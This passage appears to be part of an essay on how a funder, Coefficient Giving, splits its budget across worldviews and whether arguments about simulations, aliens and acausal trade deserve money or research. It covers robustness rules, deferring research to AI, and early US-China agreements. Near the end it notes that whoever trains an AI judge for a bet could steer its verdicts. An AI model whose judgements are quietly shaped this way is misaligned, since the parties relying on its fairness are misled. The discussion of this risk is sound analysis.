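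Funding for straightforward charity grew even faster. In December 2025, GiveWell reported that its recommendations would probably get a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending, close to the 2018 share. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the planned amount from $175 million to $1 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the total for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion.

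Coefficient Giving made the July increase mainly because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, also thought the evidence-backed grants added a little worldview diversification, but his colleague Otis Reid thought the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison already covered that benefit. Its reasons for changing its AI budget are rapid progress and the same expectation of new money. The budgets changed greatly within a year, but none of the stated reasons was a new answer to a philosophical question.

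### Do cosmic arguments get a share?

Coefficient Giving's current explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, describes four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. None of them rests on arguments about simulations, distant agents or aliens. The funder generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard.

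Its staff knew about the cosmic arguments. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked there for years, and Finnveden wrote his list of the implications of ECL while he was there. So people who took the arguments seriously had ample opportunity to propose a programme based on them, but none appears among the worldviews. This counts somewhat against acting on the arguments. But the funder also wants to attract donors, recruit staff and make its motives easy for outsiders to understand. A programme for the benefit of aliens would make all of that harder, even if the reasoning behind it were correct, so its absence is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

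The lack of a separate share may also mean less than it seems, because the funder distinguishes worldviews by the grants they favour. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had two long-term worldviews, one that counted animals and one that didn't, and decided to treat them almost as one because they favoured the same grants. By that test, someone who wants to help people now because we might be in a simulation doesn't need a separate budget, since the near-term budget already pays for the malaria nets she wants. Someone persuaded by Riché's argument about aliens would favour AI alignment over biosecurity, and Coefficient Giving already spends several times as much on AI as on biosecurity, for other reasons. A cosmic view would need its own budget only if it favoured projects nobody else wants, such as training AI systems not to settle space.

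Some of the research now happens outside Coefficient Giving, which Cotra, Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, another AI strategist, left in 2025. In its letter, Coefficient Giving names Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and METR, which tests AI models, as good places for big-picture work on AI, and says it can support such work in some cases. Research on the cosmic arguments themselves has come from individuals and small groups like the Center on Long-Term Risk, while Anthropic studies how its models reason about decision theory. Coefficient Giving also writes that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on a subject such as using AI labour for safety and a plan for funding it. The gap would be larger for a paper on the preferences of distant civilizations.

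If the money is for acting on an argument, even a tiny share, such as $100,000, may be too much for the director to set aside, since she can't tell whether the action would help or harm the agents she has in mind. Each cause also takes staff attention. Karnofsky found that a cause benefits greatly from one full-time staff member and one to three others who know it well enough to give advice. A foundation that spends $10 million a year can't staff many causes that way.

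Spending the money on research is easier to justify. Suppose $100,000 of research might produce a finding that makes the director's remaining $9.9 million do 50% more good. That finding would be worth $4.95 million to her, so the research pays for itself if the chance of getting it is above about 2%. If the chance is 5%, she gains about $250,000 worth of good for her $100,000, and might want to spend more. If no finding would persuade her to move the rest of the budget, the research is worth nothing to her. This estimate is rough, but the director can make one like it without deciding whether we live in a simulation.

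### Asking for robustness

Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make advanced AI go well. It says in its letter that it supports work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". These futures seem to differ in ordinary ways, such as how soon powerful AI arrives, but the same idea can apply to differences between theories of the cosmos.

Carlsmith's rule for action is to study strange arguments fully but be slow to act on those that oppose common sense or seem brittle. He thinks many longtermists already follow it. They work to prevent engineered pandemics, war between great powers and disasters from advanced AI, which all look worthwhile for the sake of people alive now, and they don't ask the present generation for extreme sacrifices.

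The rule separates the director's options fairly well. Malaria nets help people whether or not we are simulated and whatever aliens do. Tests that catch dangerous behaviour in AI models protect people now alive, keep their value even if aliens would settle our galaxies, and do some good in any simulation that lasts long enough for the danger to arise. Training AI systems not to settle space, however, helps only if other civilizations exist and would make good use of the space we leave them. Under Carlsmith's rule, she could pay someone to study that proposal but should hesitate to promote it.

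Karnofsky has a related preference for what he calls cluster thinking, which means judging a decision from many separate angles and limiting how much any one uncertain angle can affect the answer. The alternative is a single chain of reasoning in which every step has to be true. If a chain has six steps, and you are 80% confident in each given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%. If you instead start at even odds and have six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, the odds become 2^6, or 64 to one, a probability of about 98%.

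The comparison makes the second method look better than it is, because six arguments are seldom independent. If they all come from a group of friends who have read the same papers, they may provide little more evidence than one argument. When the stakes are enormous, 26% is also still high enough that someone who maximizes expected value would act on the chain's conclusion. Cluster thinking prevents this by limiting the chain's influence on the decision, without showing that the chain is wrong.

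Karnofsky wanted such a limit because he saw that some people's reasoning left them almost no realistic way to change their minds. They told him that the far future should come first even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be mistaken, because so much was at stake if they were right. If a conclusion still takes priority at a probability of 1%, a very good objection that halves the probability makes no difference. A funder that wants to learn from criticism needs a method that allows criticism to affect its budget.

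Carlsmith admits that both versions of the rule can reject the right action, because sometimes the right action has no intuitive appeal and looks bad from every other point of view. Anyone who applied the test strictly when Benjamin Lay was campaigning against slavery would have rejected his opinions, which went against the common sense of nearly everyone around him. No version of the test available to the director would have accepted Lay and rejected every crank of his time.

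A funder can ask for less robustness when an action is cheap and easy to reverse. The people who made Open Philanthropy's early AI safety grants felt that they were highly speculative. In 2019 the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into a training programme called MATS. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 people in each. Coefficient Giving chose this example because the grant worked, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed. But a failure would have cost only $250,000, and a funder who moved a whole budget because of a strange argument would risk much more.

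### Leaving the question for later

Carlsmith calls the usual reason for protecting the future "welfare longtermism", because it concerns the wellbeing of the people who will live then. Wisdom longtermism values the future for what people will understand and be able to do. A more capable civilization could learn more about simulations and distant agents, and do more about what it learned. It might decide that dealing with other civilizations or creating new universes was important, or it might find a flaw in all of these arguments. Either way, humanity first has to get through the arrival of advanced AI without a catastrophe or a permanent mistake.

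This allows the director to give cosmic arguments some weight while funding much the same work as before. Carlsmith worries about how comfortable that is, and warns against approving of words like "caution" and "wisdom" while forgetting that delay has downsides. Our descendants also may not be wiser as well as more powerful, and a grant that speeds up AI might make them powerful before they are wise.

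Some AI strategists make a more specific case for delay. They expect AI to increase the world's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though they would not be surprised by anything from eighteen months to fifteen years. They think research done now will add little to what follows, unless it helps with decisions that people have to make before then. They would therefore study the early part of the transition first, including how institutions will change and which early choices will be hard to reverse, and start by assuming that questions about later stages can wait. On acausal trade, they would clarify the basic concepts and look for ways it could matter early. They doubt that more detailed arguments about it will change much about what anyone should do in the next few years.

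One critic put numbers on this. Suppose there is a probability p that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, which makes our own work a hundredth as valuable, and otherwise it does none. The value of working on the question now is then

(1 − p) + p/100

of what it would be without the prospect of help. This is about half if p is 50%, 11% if p is 90% and 2% if p is 99%. The best project on one subject can easily be more than twice as valuable as the best on another, so a 50% chance of help is a reason to do less work on a question but not to drop it. The critic doubted that p would often be above 90%. AI may get much better at engineering before it gets better at philosophy, outsiders may not have access to the best systems, and people may need the answer earlier than they expect.

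The strategists replied that a technological leap could easily make p higher than 90% for some questions. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The strategists also suggested considering the worlds where help doesn't arrive in time separately. Our work is worth more than the formula implies if it could make an unusually large difference in those worlds, and less if they are nearly hopeless.

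Cosmic arguments seem like a subject that can wait, because few present decisions depend on them. But someone will have to judge the answers that AI systems produce, and people who have never worked on acausal reasoning may be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. That is a reason to keep a few researchers on the subject, which is roughly what Carlsmith recommends.

### Agreements that have to come early

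Waiting can also destroy an opportunity by revealing the answer. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only while nobody knows whether lightning will strike it.

Its main example concerns the United States and China. Suppose that one of them will gain a decisive advantage from AI and end up with 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Suppose also that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. A side with probability p of winning then values its gamble as highly as a guaranteed

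10,000^p

units. At even odds, that is only 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each is therefore far better for both of them. But if one side comes to think it has a 95% chance of winning, its gamble is worth about 6,310 units to it, and it will reject an equal split. It might still accept 7,000. Once it has won, it has no reason of this kind to offer anything.

Such an agreement would be very hard to enforce, because a side that later became able to take everything would be tempted to do so. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win with a single betrayal, and could use AI systems to monitor and enforce the terms. It considers deals between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement but the least tractable. Because so much is at stake, a rash deal could do lasting damage.

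This gives strategists a reason to study agreements on Earth before AI makes the research easy. It also lends some support to Finnveden's warning that AI systems could lose chances to cooperate with distant agents by learning certain facts too soon. Studying agreements on Earth doesn't require anyone to bargain with aliens, because the United States and China each know that the other exists, have some idea of what it wants and can inspect what it does.

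Forethought describes another kind of deal, in which people bet on philosophical questions. In its example, Ava would value resources much more if there are objective moral facts, while Ben would value them about the same either way. They could agree that he pays her if later reflection supports such facts and that she pays him if it doesn't. The director could make a similar agreement with a foundation that takes acausal reasoning more seriously than she does. She might promise it $1 million if evidential decision theory is well supported by an agreed date, and receive $1 million if it isn't. The foundation would have more money in the case where it thinks money matters most, and she wouldn't have to spend anything on distant agents today.

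The two sides of the bet would need a judge, and Forethought proposes an AI model that both trust, with the question and the tests of the model's fairness agreed in advance. This might be difficult. In the experiments on decision theory, a little training on games changed Kimi's answers, so whoever chose or trained the judge might be able to determine who wins the bet.

### Successors who may never exist

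Deferring also assumes that there will be wiser people to defer to. Carlsmith warned that there may be none if we live in a simulation or if nearly all civilizations at our stage soon fail.

Suppose the director could hold her money for ten years and, thanks to better research, do three times as much good with it. If the probability that our world ends before then is s, waiting is worth 3 × (1 − s) times as much as spending now, so she should wait unless s is above two thirds. Even if she thinks there is a 25% chance that we are in a simulation and assumes that every simulation would end within ten years, waiting is worth 2.25 times as much. If she agrees with Thomas that we are almost certainly simulated, and still expects the simulation to end that soon, she should spend everything now. So she needs at least a rough opinion about simulations before she can decide to leave the subject to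 her successors.

But she can postpone the research without postponing the spending, as Coefficient Giving is doing. It is speeding up its global health grants, partly because it expects that advanced AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less help later. One of the 2026 grants in Reid's announcement pays for more than 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria. Those nets will protect the people who sleep under them even if we are in a simulation that ends in twenty years.
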